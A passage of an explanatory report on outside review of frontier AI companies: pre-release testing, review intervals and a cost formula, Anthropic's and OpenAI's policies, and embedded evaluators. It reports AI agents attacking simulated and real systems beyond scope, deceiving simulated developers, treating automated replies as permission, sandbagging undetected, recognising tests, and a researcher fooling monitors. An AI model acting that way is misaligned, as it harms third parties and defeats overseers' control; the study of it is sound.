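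The parties must also decide which safeguards to leave on. Testers who want to know what the model can do need a version with little safety training and without the filters that block dangerous requests. If this version can't do anything dangerous, the quality of the filters matters much less. If it can, the test shows only that the company needs good safeguards. Someone still has to try to break them, using the product with all the safeguards that customers will face, to find out what an attacker could get from it.

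Testers often get less time than they need. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI gave testers a few days for evaluations, down from weeks or months. It lists less than a week for the o3 model in 2025 and more than six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The GPT-4 figure comes from OpenAI and the o3 figure from the newspaper's sources, so they may not measure quite the same thing.

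CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, shows that a tester who stops early can underestimate the flaws it finds. The team had early access, which helped it understand how the system was built, and later attacked the released product. It found two security flaws but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

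Some tests also take a long time to run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built to test whether models can break into well-defended systems. Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. A tester with one copy of the network and five days would finish two such runs. More copies would allow more runs, but staff would still have to read the transcripts to find out why the model succeeded or failed. Cutting runs short is risky because AISI has found that a model's measured ability changes when it is allowed to use more computing power.

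Testers also need time to find their own mistakes. In Zero Energy, an error in the router's settings gave the models an easier starting position than AISI had intended. Developers make such mistakes too. OpenAI misconfigured its tests of Astra on health questions and corrected the published scores 19 days after launch. If the test period includes no spare time to catch errors like these, the people deciding on the release can end up relying on faulty results.

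The report should state which version was tested, which safeguards were on, how long the tests took, and what the tester had no time or permission to examine. The company needs a draft before it decides on the release. If it first sees the findings just before the launch, it can do little about them except postpone.

In a voluntary test, the company decides whether the results should delay the launch. It should agree with the tester beforehand on which results would do so. For example, it might postpone if the tester can get seriously dangerous help from the product with every safeguard on and engineers can't fix the problem before the planned launch. Without such an agreement, the two sides will be arguing about what counts as serious when the launch date is already set.

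### When the model changes after the test

A test result applies to the version the tester examined, and companies often keep changing a model until shortly before release. How much the tester has to redo depends on the change. Another round of post-training can alter what the model refuses and how it behaves, so she would have to repeat most of her work. If the company adds a new filter, her findings about the model without it still hold, but she would have to retest how well the product resists attack.

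A company can also change the product without changing the model. On 29 September, 26 days after it released Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card for a product called dots, always-on agents powered by Astra. A test of Astra in ordinary sessions might reveal little about how it behaves in an always-on agent. OpenAI's trouble with its long-running model suggests that task length matters, even when the rest of the setup stays the same.

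A full retest after every late change would make it nearly impossible to release anything. Testers can instead run a small set of their most informative tests on the final version, but this can easily miss problems. If a model behaves badly in 10% of runs, a 20-run recheck will show no bad behaviour about one time in eight. A clean recheck therefore reasonably supports releasing a version with a minor change, but it is not enough if the company has retrained the model on new kinds of tasks.

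The simplest protection is a date after which the company changes the release version only to make urgent security fixes. If the freeze starts ten working days before launch, some improvements will miss the release, though the company can usually put them in the next update.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in real use. It may behave worse, for example, if it infers that the people and computers around it are simulated and that nobody can get hurt.

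OpenAI looks for this by reading the reasoning that Astra writes down before it acts and counting how often the model considers how someone will grade or monitor it. This method finds only what the model writes, and Astra's written reasoning reveals less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so undetected. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms on purpose without being told to, but if it did, the usual monitoring might miss it. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

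A model may be able to work out who is testing it. AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and took some initial measures to hide its location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

More realistic tests can help. In 2025, AISI built coding tasks that GPT-5 and three Claude models, one of them not yet released, could distinguish from real use barely better than chance. Those models are much weaker than Astra, so testers would need to repeat the check on each new model. They can also compare runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't, although a model may suspect a test without writing so.

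Logs from internal use are valuable because they record how a model behaves during real work. If a model stays within its permissions in every test but sometimes ignores them while fixing an employee's code, the logs are better evidence than the tests of what customers will experience. A company that reviews internal use properly therefore gives the release reviewer a record she could not have produced herself.

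### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested Astra before its release, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) summarises the results. The institute gave the model a cybersecurity task in a simulated environment to see whether it would attack targets outside the task. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block hacking, were switched off. AISI looked in particular for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

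Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities and deceived simulated software developers to get malicious code accepted. The attacks involved no real systems. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

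Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This behaviour also matters outside the laboratory because people do set up agents to run with automatic approvals, although a company could call the test faulty on the grounds that no sensible supervisor would answer that way.

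OpenAI, by contrast, found Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and in the simulated coding work Sol received 73 serious flags to Astra's 34. Both sets of results can be right, because OpenAI's simulation drew on its employees' coding tasks, whereas AISI used a hacking exercise that it had designed around earlier failures. Completing an attack also takes skill, so Sol may have tried more often than its 6.3% suggests and failed. But skill can't be the whole explanation, because AISI found that Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than Sol.

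The disagreement is a good argument for outside review before release. If OpenAI had relied on its own comparison, it would have seen only that the new model was roughly twice as well behaved as the last one, but AISI's test found a situation in which the new model was considerably worse.

AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation, but it names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. The 29.2% was also measured without OpenAI's standard safeguards, which are designed to block such attacks, so it does not describe the product that customers received. To decide on release, OpenAI would also need a result with the safeguards on.

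| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra may have critical cyber capabilities | 27 before |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra meets its Critical threshold | 2 before |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra with a system card that includes AISI's findings | 0 |
| 9 September | OpenAI revises the card's account of its alignment tests and their limits | 6 after |
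| 28 September | AISI publishes its own account of the simulated attacks | 25 after |
| 1 December | AISI publishes Astra's results on the Zero Energy network | 89 after |

In its August announcement, OpenAI wrote that it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test the model's capabilities. If that work started only then, the outside testers had less than four weeks to do it. OpenAI reached its own conclusion about the Critical threshold two days before the launch. As part of its evidence, it reported that Astra had broken out of a web browser's protections and taken full control of a hardened operating system. Outside testers who first learned this two days before the launch would have had no time to change their plans.

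OpenAI knew of AISI's finding when it released the model. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's account of the launch, mentions that Astra went out of scope in a minority of cases even when AISI made the scope explicit. Customers could therefore read the developer's summary immediately, but they waited 25 days for AISI's own full account of the test and its limits. A company and a tester could agree to publish on the same day. If not, the tester could publish a one-page statement at launch and the details later.

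The Zero Energy results took even longer to come out. Astra broke into the simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI lists many caveats, including that no security team was watching the network and that the safeguards were off. The result fits OpenAI's Critical rating, but organisations that had to defend themselves against such models didn't get this public confirmation until almost three months after the release.

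Another outside tester found limits to Astra's abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports attacks on current commercial software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Astra improved substantially on the easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none of the elite ones. Reviewers who use different tests can give a company a much better idea of where a model's abilities end, although each also needs the company's time and staff.

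### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI's own tests were enough for it to shelve the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for dishonesty and readiness to act without permission. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links this decision to the concern, raised by AISI's results, that existing protections might not be enough for future models.

The two cases are too different to show that internal tests can stop a release and external ones can't. AISI had examined Astra with a layer of protection removed, and OpenAI could reasonably believe that the complete product was safer. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the company was comparing a new version with one it was already selling, and could keep selling the old one. OpenAI made the decision both times, and no outside reviewer had the power to overrule it if it had judged GPT-6.1 Astra acceptable.

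OpenAI has since introduced GPT-6.2 Astra, and its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, emphasises better documents, scientific work and lower prices. AISI found that this model also broke into the Zero Energy network in every completed run, with a median time of 15.4 hours, about a third of the first Astra's time. Shelving one model did little to reduce reviewers' work, because its successor was more efficient at the same dangerous task and needed its own review.

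### What the EU Code requires before a model goes on sale

In the European Union, companies that sign the safety part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified, independent evaluators test their most advanced models as part of the risk assessment before sale. They also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model, which should include the evaluators' findings or explain why there were none. They don't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the model before selling it.

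A company can do without outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are sensible, but companies could easily overuse them. Judging by its name, GPT-6.1 Astra might have seemed a modest update to a model that outsiders had just examined, but its behaviour had become worse, and the company could know this only by testing. Before accepting that a new model is similar enough, a reviewer should ask for test results on behaviour as well as capability. The exception for a failed search may matter more if evaluators remain as overstretched as Axios describes. A company can reduce the problem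 by booking evaluators months ahead, before it knows the exact launch date.

The Code ties the outside evaluation to the date of sale, so it does little to cover the months when only staff use the model. A company that wants to address METR's concern has to arrange an earlier review itself.

### When the test causes the harm

Testing a model for dangerous abilities means giving it the chance to use them. In 2026, several tests harmed people outside the laboratory, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cybersecurity evaluations. The tests ran in another company's environment, which a configuration error had left connected to the open internet.

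AISI had a similar incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by AI agents against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As the software developer Simon Willison points out, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. The agents therefore did not have to escape from anything. Willison finds it entirely unsurprising that they attacked real targets with that setup.

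AISI chose this setup to find out what the models could do under permissive conditions. But a model can do more damage when a test gives it more freedom, while a closed simulation makes it easier for the model to notice that its surroundings aren't real. AISI ran into the second problem with Astra. The model's attacks stayed inside a simulation, but its awareness of the simulation became the main reason to doubt the results.

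By 1 October, AISI had made its test environment more secure and described what remained to be done. OpenAI promised in August to give its testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk work. A company should see evidence of such controls before it hands over a model with its safeguards removed. It can ask the tester to show that the environment has no route to the internet, or only the routes the test requires, and that someone who can stop every agent at once is monitoring the test. When several organisations are involved, the agreement should name the person who checks the internet connection. In Anthropic's case, the company was running the evaluation in an environment that another firm provided, and in such arrangements each side may assume that the other has checked.

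These incidents can also stop outside testing altogether. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July. A halt protects the public from further accidents, but any release that depends on such an evaluation must wait or go ahead without it. The company and its reviewers should agree in advance on what to do in that case. One workable rule is to keep the model in limited internal use until testing resumes, and to allow an earlier release only if the company removes or restricts the abilities that outsiders haven't been able to test.

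## Periodic reviews and how far apart to hold them

Controls can fail while the model stays the same. Suppose a company's alert system pages two engineers, one of them changes teams in April, and nobody updates the list. A review before the next launch may miss this, because the reviewer is there to test the new model and the alert system looks the same as last time. If the company launches nothing for the rest of the year, there is no launch review. A reviewer who comes every six months and checks each time who answered the last ten alerts has a good chance of finding the gap.

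Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed a real lapse of this kind. A blogger's reading of the report, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights an eleven-month gap in the company's filters for dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The gap must have begun by September 2025, so Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, had missed it.

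Reviews on fixed dates also cover models that are never released to the public. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), each Risk Report covers all the company's public models. It also covers any internal model whose risks, from misbehaviour in high-stakes settings or from automating research, significantly exceed those of the models in earlier reports. A model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is automatically included. Anthropic could use such a model for a year without launching it, so a review tied to launch would miss it.

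Some questions concern the whole company, such as whether its monitoring software works equally well for every team. METR, which had just tried a periodic assessment, argues in its *Progress Report* (2026) that for risks from misaligned models, periodic assessments of a company look much more promising than the current practice of assessing one model when it goes on sale.

### METR's review of four companies

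METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, assesses whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It covers the companies as they were between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with each one on what it could disclose. It then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval.

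METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It judged means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. Where success is easy to check, as in rewriting a program or looking for security holes, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

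To judge the agents' motives, METR collected incidents from public documents, the companies' private accounts and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and that someone could disable or fool them. In a separate exercise, a METR researcher had spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model and had beaten the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have exposed the attack almost immediately. The most advanced models have to reason in words to do hard tasks, so METR thinks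 current models would find it very hard to do what its researcher did.

METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this reassurance to weaken substantially within months.

The finding about monitors is the best argument for periodic reviews. The same monitoring software is used on one model after another, so a weakness in it isn't tied to any one launch. A reviewer testing a single model before release would have little reason to spend weeks attacking that software.

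METR says the pilot did not provide robust accountability. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its unpublished information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had started and then left. The companies could redact or anonymise what they had supplied, and METR noted this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also admits that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

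The central conclusion probably holds despite these concessions, since METR had access to the models themselves and stands by what it wrote. But readers will learn almost nothing about which of the four companies has the weakest monitors. A second round would also make it harder for a company to exit silently, because readers would notice if one from the first report was missing, although they couldn't tell whether it had walked out, declined or never been invited.

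METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second four-company report seems to have appeared yet. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a different kind of review, covering one company and assessing how much AI is speeding up its research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In the spring report, by contrast, METR stated that redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it marked.

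The first report reached the public 64 days after the assessment window closed, though the companies got their private reports sooner and could start on repairs. Less than two months after the public report, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Working out an interval

A simple model with four quantities helps in choosing how far apart to hold reviews. C is the cost of one review, including staff time. T is the number of years between reviews. L is the number of new faults that arise in a year, and D is the harm that one fault does if it goes unnoticed for a year.

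A company that holds a review every T years pays for 1/T reviews a year, which costs C/T. Faults start at random moments. One that starts just after a review waits almost the whole interval for discovery, and one that starts just before a review waits almost no time, so the average detection delay is T/2 if the reviewer finds everything. With L faults a year, each doing harm at rate D, the yearly harm is LDT/2. The total yearly cost is therefore

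C/T + LDT/2

Longer intervals shrink the first term and enlarge the second. The total is lowest where lengthening the interval slightly would save exactly as much in fees as it adds in harm. Setting the derivative, −C/T² + LD/2, to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2C/LD)

Suppose a review costs $1 million, two faults arise each year, and each would do $4 million of harm if it lasted a year. Then the best interval is T = √(2/8) = 0.5 years, or six months. At that interval, the company spends $2 million a year on reviews and suffers $2 million a year of harm. These two amounts are always equal at the best interval, so a company that spends far more on reviews than its undetected faults cost it is probably reviewing too often.

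Reviewers sometimes miss faults. If each review has an independent chance q of finding a given fault, the average delay before it is found becomes T(1/q − 1/2). With q at one half, a fault survives one review on average, so it lasts T/2 + T = 1.5T. In the example, this shortens the best interval from six months to about three and a half and raises the lowest possible cost from $4 million to about $6.9 million.

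| Interval | Yearly cost of reviews | Total if reviews find every fault | Total if each review finds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $4 million | $5 million | $7 million |
| 6 months | $2 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| 12 months | $1 million | $5 million | $13 million |

In the middle column, choosing an interval twice or half the best length raises the total by only a quarter, which is encouraging for anyone who has to guess at the inputs. Because the best interval depends on the square root of D, a company would have to misjudge D by a factor of four to make that mistake. Long intervals raise the total more in the last column, because every missed fault remains for another full year.

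Better reviews can be worth more than extra ones. In the example, the company would do equally well with $1 million reviews that find half the faults or $3 million reviews that find them all, provided it held each kind at its own best interval. If the thorough reviews cost less than $3 million each, they are the better choice.

The company can check how good its reviewers are by working out when each fault began. If it holds reviews every six months and they catch everything, the faults they find should be about three months old on average. If the average age is nine months, the reviewers are probably missing half the faults at each review. Faults that nobody ever finds don't enter the average, so this check overstates how good the reviewers are.

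The best interval between reviews is shorter when systems change faster. If a company's systems start changing twice as quickly and faults arise twice as often, the six-month interval in the example falls to a little over four months. Repair time doesn't affect the best interval. If the company takes two months to fix each fault after discovering it, the yearly harm rises by about $1.3 million no matter how often reviews are held.

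### Where the formula misleads

The formula treats harm as something that builds up steadily, but theft of a model's weights does most of its damage at once, and nobody can reverse it. If a thief needs a week to find and use an opening, a monthly review has roughly a one in four chance of falling within that week, and a six-monthly review about one in 26. Even monthly reviews would be very expensive and would usually come too late. The company needs controls that work all the time against faults like this, perhaps with evaluators who have standing access. The periodic reviewer can check that those controls still work.

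The version of the formula with missed faults also assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching a fault. But a reviewer who only reads documents will miss an unanswered pager in January and miss it again in July for the same reason. If her method can't detect half of all faults, halving the interval finds the other half sooner but still misses these. Alternating two methods would help more. If reviews every six months alternated between reading documents and testing the alert system live, the pager fault would last six months on average, assuming the live test always exposed it.

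Finally, the formula assumes that when faults arise has nothing to do with when reviews are held. The review-time behaviour that Homewood and colleagues describe breaks this assumption. If a fault disappears for two weeks each June, reviews held in those weeks can miss it every year.

### Evidence on announced and unannounced inspections

Regulators in other fields have long worried about this, but the evidence is mixed. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial in Denmark. Of the 23 participating public hospitals, 12 received unannounced inspections and 11 announced ones. Inspectors scored them on 113 indicators, and the researchers expected the unannounced visits to uncover more failures. The two groups differed by 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.5 to 1.3, so the trial found no detectable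 effect and makes a large one unlikely.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted to nearly 2,000 American hospitals during the week of a surprise inspection with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. In inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days of admission, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks. At major teaching hospitals, the figures were 5.93% and 6.41%. The study was not a randomised trial, but hospitals can't choose the week of a surprise inspection, so the two groups of patients should have been similar.

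Air pollution offers a clear example of behaviour changing with a monitoring schedule. Some American stations take a reading only every sixth day, on published dates. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite data and found that the air was dirtier on days without a reading. The difference was less than 2% on average, and was largest in periods when a city was at risk of breaking the limits.

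These results are compatible. Giving no notice may make little difference to things that staff can't fix in a week, such as whether a hospital has a written procedure and has trained people to follow it. But staff can become more careful within an hour of an inspector arriving, so even a surprise visit shows them working more carefully than usual. A reviewer at an AI company has an advantage over hospital inspectors, because the company's systems record what people did before she arrived. She can ask for the alert logs from a past month without saying in advance which month she will choose. That removes most of the benefit of preparing for her visit, even if everyone knows the date.

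Surprise reviews are worth their drawbacks when reviewers can't find what they need in logs, as with a shutdown drill. But completely random dates delay detection. If reviews average two a year, the mean detection delay is six months with completely random dates, compared with three for evenly spaced reviews, because random dates leave some very long gaps and many faults start in those. Holding one review at a random date within each half-year works better. The mean delay is then three and a half months, and staff can't be sure of the date until the reviewer arrives, except towards the end of a half-year that hasn't yet had its review.

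### Annual reviews

Homewood and colleagues keep to a twelve-month interval even in the most thorough version of their proposal. The worked example gives six months, but it assumes a review costs $1 million, and a thorough one costs more. At $4 million, with the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives exactly one year. That interval is reasonable for a deep review of controls that change slowly, but harder to defend for judgements about what the models can do, which may be out of date long before the year is up.

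Illinois will require annual audits by law from 2028. A fixed yearly date in law prevents companies from putting off the audit in a busy quarter, but it sets only a minimum. A company whose systems change every few weeks will also need reviews between audits.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes describe commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Agreeing to have an auditor doesn't determine how often audits happen, so a company that signed would still have to choose an interval or let the auditor choose it.

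### Anthropic's move from three months to six

Anthropic has tried a much shorter interval. Its first policy called for the company to run a full round of its own tests every three months, in addition to any set off by the compute trigger. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024.

Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that it finished a round of tests three days late and used the extra time to get more out of the model, which improved the results. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. According to the policy's changelog, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

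The company overran its deadline by only three days, which weakens the objection that it gave itself a longer one after missing the first. The missing techniques are also the sort of thing that hurried people leave out. Tests without them tend to make a model look weaker than it is, so a rushed schedule can repeatedly produce false reassurance.

The worked example supports the change. If three-monthly reviews find half the faults, they cost the company $7 million a year in total. Six-monthly reviews at the same price do better if they find more than about 57%. Six-monthly reviews therefore need to be only slightly more thorough to justify the longer wait, at least while faults arise at a modest rate. Anthropic's episode concerned its own testers, but outside reviewers who also have to learn the company's systems would probably be under even more pressure on a three-month cycle.

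Models were also improving more slowly in 2024. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic now develops its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Six months in 2026 may therefore bring as much change as a full year did recently. This weakens the case for the longer interval, though it doesn't make hurried tests any better.

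### When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The version of the policy in force from 8 July 2026 includes this schedule and several other duties, only some of which involve outsiders.

| Duty | When it falls due | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report | Every 3 to 6 months, describing the company as it was no more than 30 days before publication | Anthropic |
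| Extra analysis of a public model | When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed | Anthropic |
| Extra analysis of an internal model | Within 30 days of deciding that its risks significantly exceed those already analysed in public | Anthropic |
| External review of a Risk Report | When the report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted", or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks | At least one outside reviewer |
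| Procedural compliance review | About once a year | A third party |

The two conditions for a compulsory external review are narrow. A model is highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model can cross that threshold in either of two ways. It could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy puts at within a factor of five. Or AI progress could reach double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. In the second case, automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

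A report is significantly redacted if its redactions would keep readers of the public version from meaningfully judging whether Anthropic's conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (who is in charge of the policy), the board or the Trust can decide that a report meets this definition. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

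When a review is due, Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report and decided on any deployment that depends on it. The reviewer's criticism comes too late to inform that decision, though it can lead the company to reverse it or change the next one. Anthropic hopes to have external reviews finished before the board sees a report, and may require this later.

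In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary on the February 2026 version, Williams and Freund welcome the Risk Reports but object that they still rest largely on self-reporting. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Anthropic answers that no well-established organisations exist to do such reviews. Williams and Freund reply that a firm commitment to hire them would help create them. Anthropic has since given the Trust the power to demand a review and to approve the choice of reviewer. The Trust's power is the stronger of the two triggers because it doesn't depend on the company's managers first declaring that they have crossed a threshold.

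By November 2026, people outside Anthropic were arguing about whether it had crossed its policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because of AI more than anything else. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. The policy requires a doubling, and the estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so Anthropic could reasonably disagree. But the company's own reading of the evidence determines whether it owes the public an outside review. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, promised on 5 November to publish an analysis within weeks of where Anthropic stands against its policy.

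### How the outside reviews have gone

Anthropic has invited outside reviews without waiting for the trigger that makes them compulsory. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February Risk Report that deals with automated research. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

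Much of that evidence came from a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The report left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it completely. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. METR ended up agreeing because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field.

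This result is useful for planning periodic reviews because the company would probably have repeated the survey with the same errors in its next report if nobody had looked at the method. The delay of more than two months also helped METR, because by May it knew things about the model that nobody could have known in February.

The August report received two reviews. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither. A review of this kind can find a weak argument but has little chance of finding a control that stopped working in April, because the reviewer sees only what the company knows and has written down.

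For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much more information, including extensive unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The second judgement is more useful for deciding how far apart to hold reviews, because an early warning loses its value if a review comes too late.

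METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it describes and 83 days after the Risk Report came out. If Anthropic had been publishing every three months, the short end of its range, the next Risk Report would have been due nine days later, too soon to collect new evidence in response. With six months between reports, the company would have had about three months. A company that wants to publish every three months therefore has to start its reviews earlier, for example by giving reviewers the data as it comes in, or accept that each report will repeat the mistakes of the last.

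## Continuous review by evaluators inside the company

METR's November review of Anthropic described the company as it had been 113 days earlier. Such delays arise partly because each review is a separate visit that requires a new agreement, new data requests and time to learn how the company works. The alternative is standing access, which lets outside evaluators review the company continuously.

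Standing access takes two forms. An embedded evaluator works inside the company much as an employee would, reading internal documents, talking to staff and running her own tests. With automated monitoring, the reviewer stays outside the company, and software alerts her when the company changes a model or a safeguard. The agreements Anthropic and OpenAI announced in late 2026 mostly concern embedded evaluators.

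### Seeing decisions as the company makes them

An annual reviewer sees most decisions long after the company has acted on them. Suppose engineers argue on Monday about whether a filter is ready, managers approve it on Wednesday, and someone writes a summary on Friday. The annual reviewer reads the summary in December, and a serious objection may take up only half a sentence in it. An embedded evaluator could read the argument on Monday and ask for a missing test before Wednesday. At OpenAI, she could read the dissent report on a planned training run before senior leaders decide whether to approve the run.

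With standing access, there is also no review date for staff to prepare for. People may still be more careful while the evaluator is present, but few can keep that up all year.

An evaluator inside the company can learn things that nobody has written down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argues in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees show evaluators their blind spots.

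But an on-site evaluator can miss a fault such as an out-of-date alert list, especially if she is busy studying training data. Software that compares the list with the staff directory every night would find the mismatch.

### Automated monitoring

Suppose a reviewer has approved a product on condition that the model and its safeguards stay the same. She and the company list what must not change without her knowledge, such as the digital fingerprint of the model's files, the filter settings and the network restrictions. A program checks these items every hour and notifies her of any difference, so she doesn't have to rely on someone at the company remembering to tell her. She then decides whether her conclusion still holds.

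Software can also test safeguards. Anthropic might have found the eleven-month gap in its filters much sooner if a program had tested every route into its models each day with sample dangerous requests and reported the results to someone outside the company.

It is difficult to choose which changes a person should review. If a company makes 200 changes a week, two of them important, and each triggers an alert that takes half an hour to assess, the reviewer spends 100 hours a week finding those two. Software that passed on only a tenth of the alerts would cut this to ten hours, but it might discard one of the important changes. The reviewer also depends on the company's data. In 2026, OpenAI's monitoring underrated the severity of some of its agents' escapes, and an outsider who received only those ratings would have made the same mistake. The reviewer therefore needs some of the raw records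 as well.

OpenAI has an arrangement somewhat like this with Goodfire, a lab that studies the inner workings of models. Goodfire's researchers will use its software to analyse models during training. However, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as calling its own researchers the "primary audience" for this work. The arrangement would serve as outside review only if the alerts also reached someone who could act on them without OpenAI's permission.

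### Amodei's commitment and METR's team at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development of the most capable models. Embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan, and he committed Anthropic to taking it without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment.

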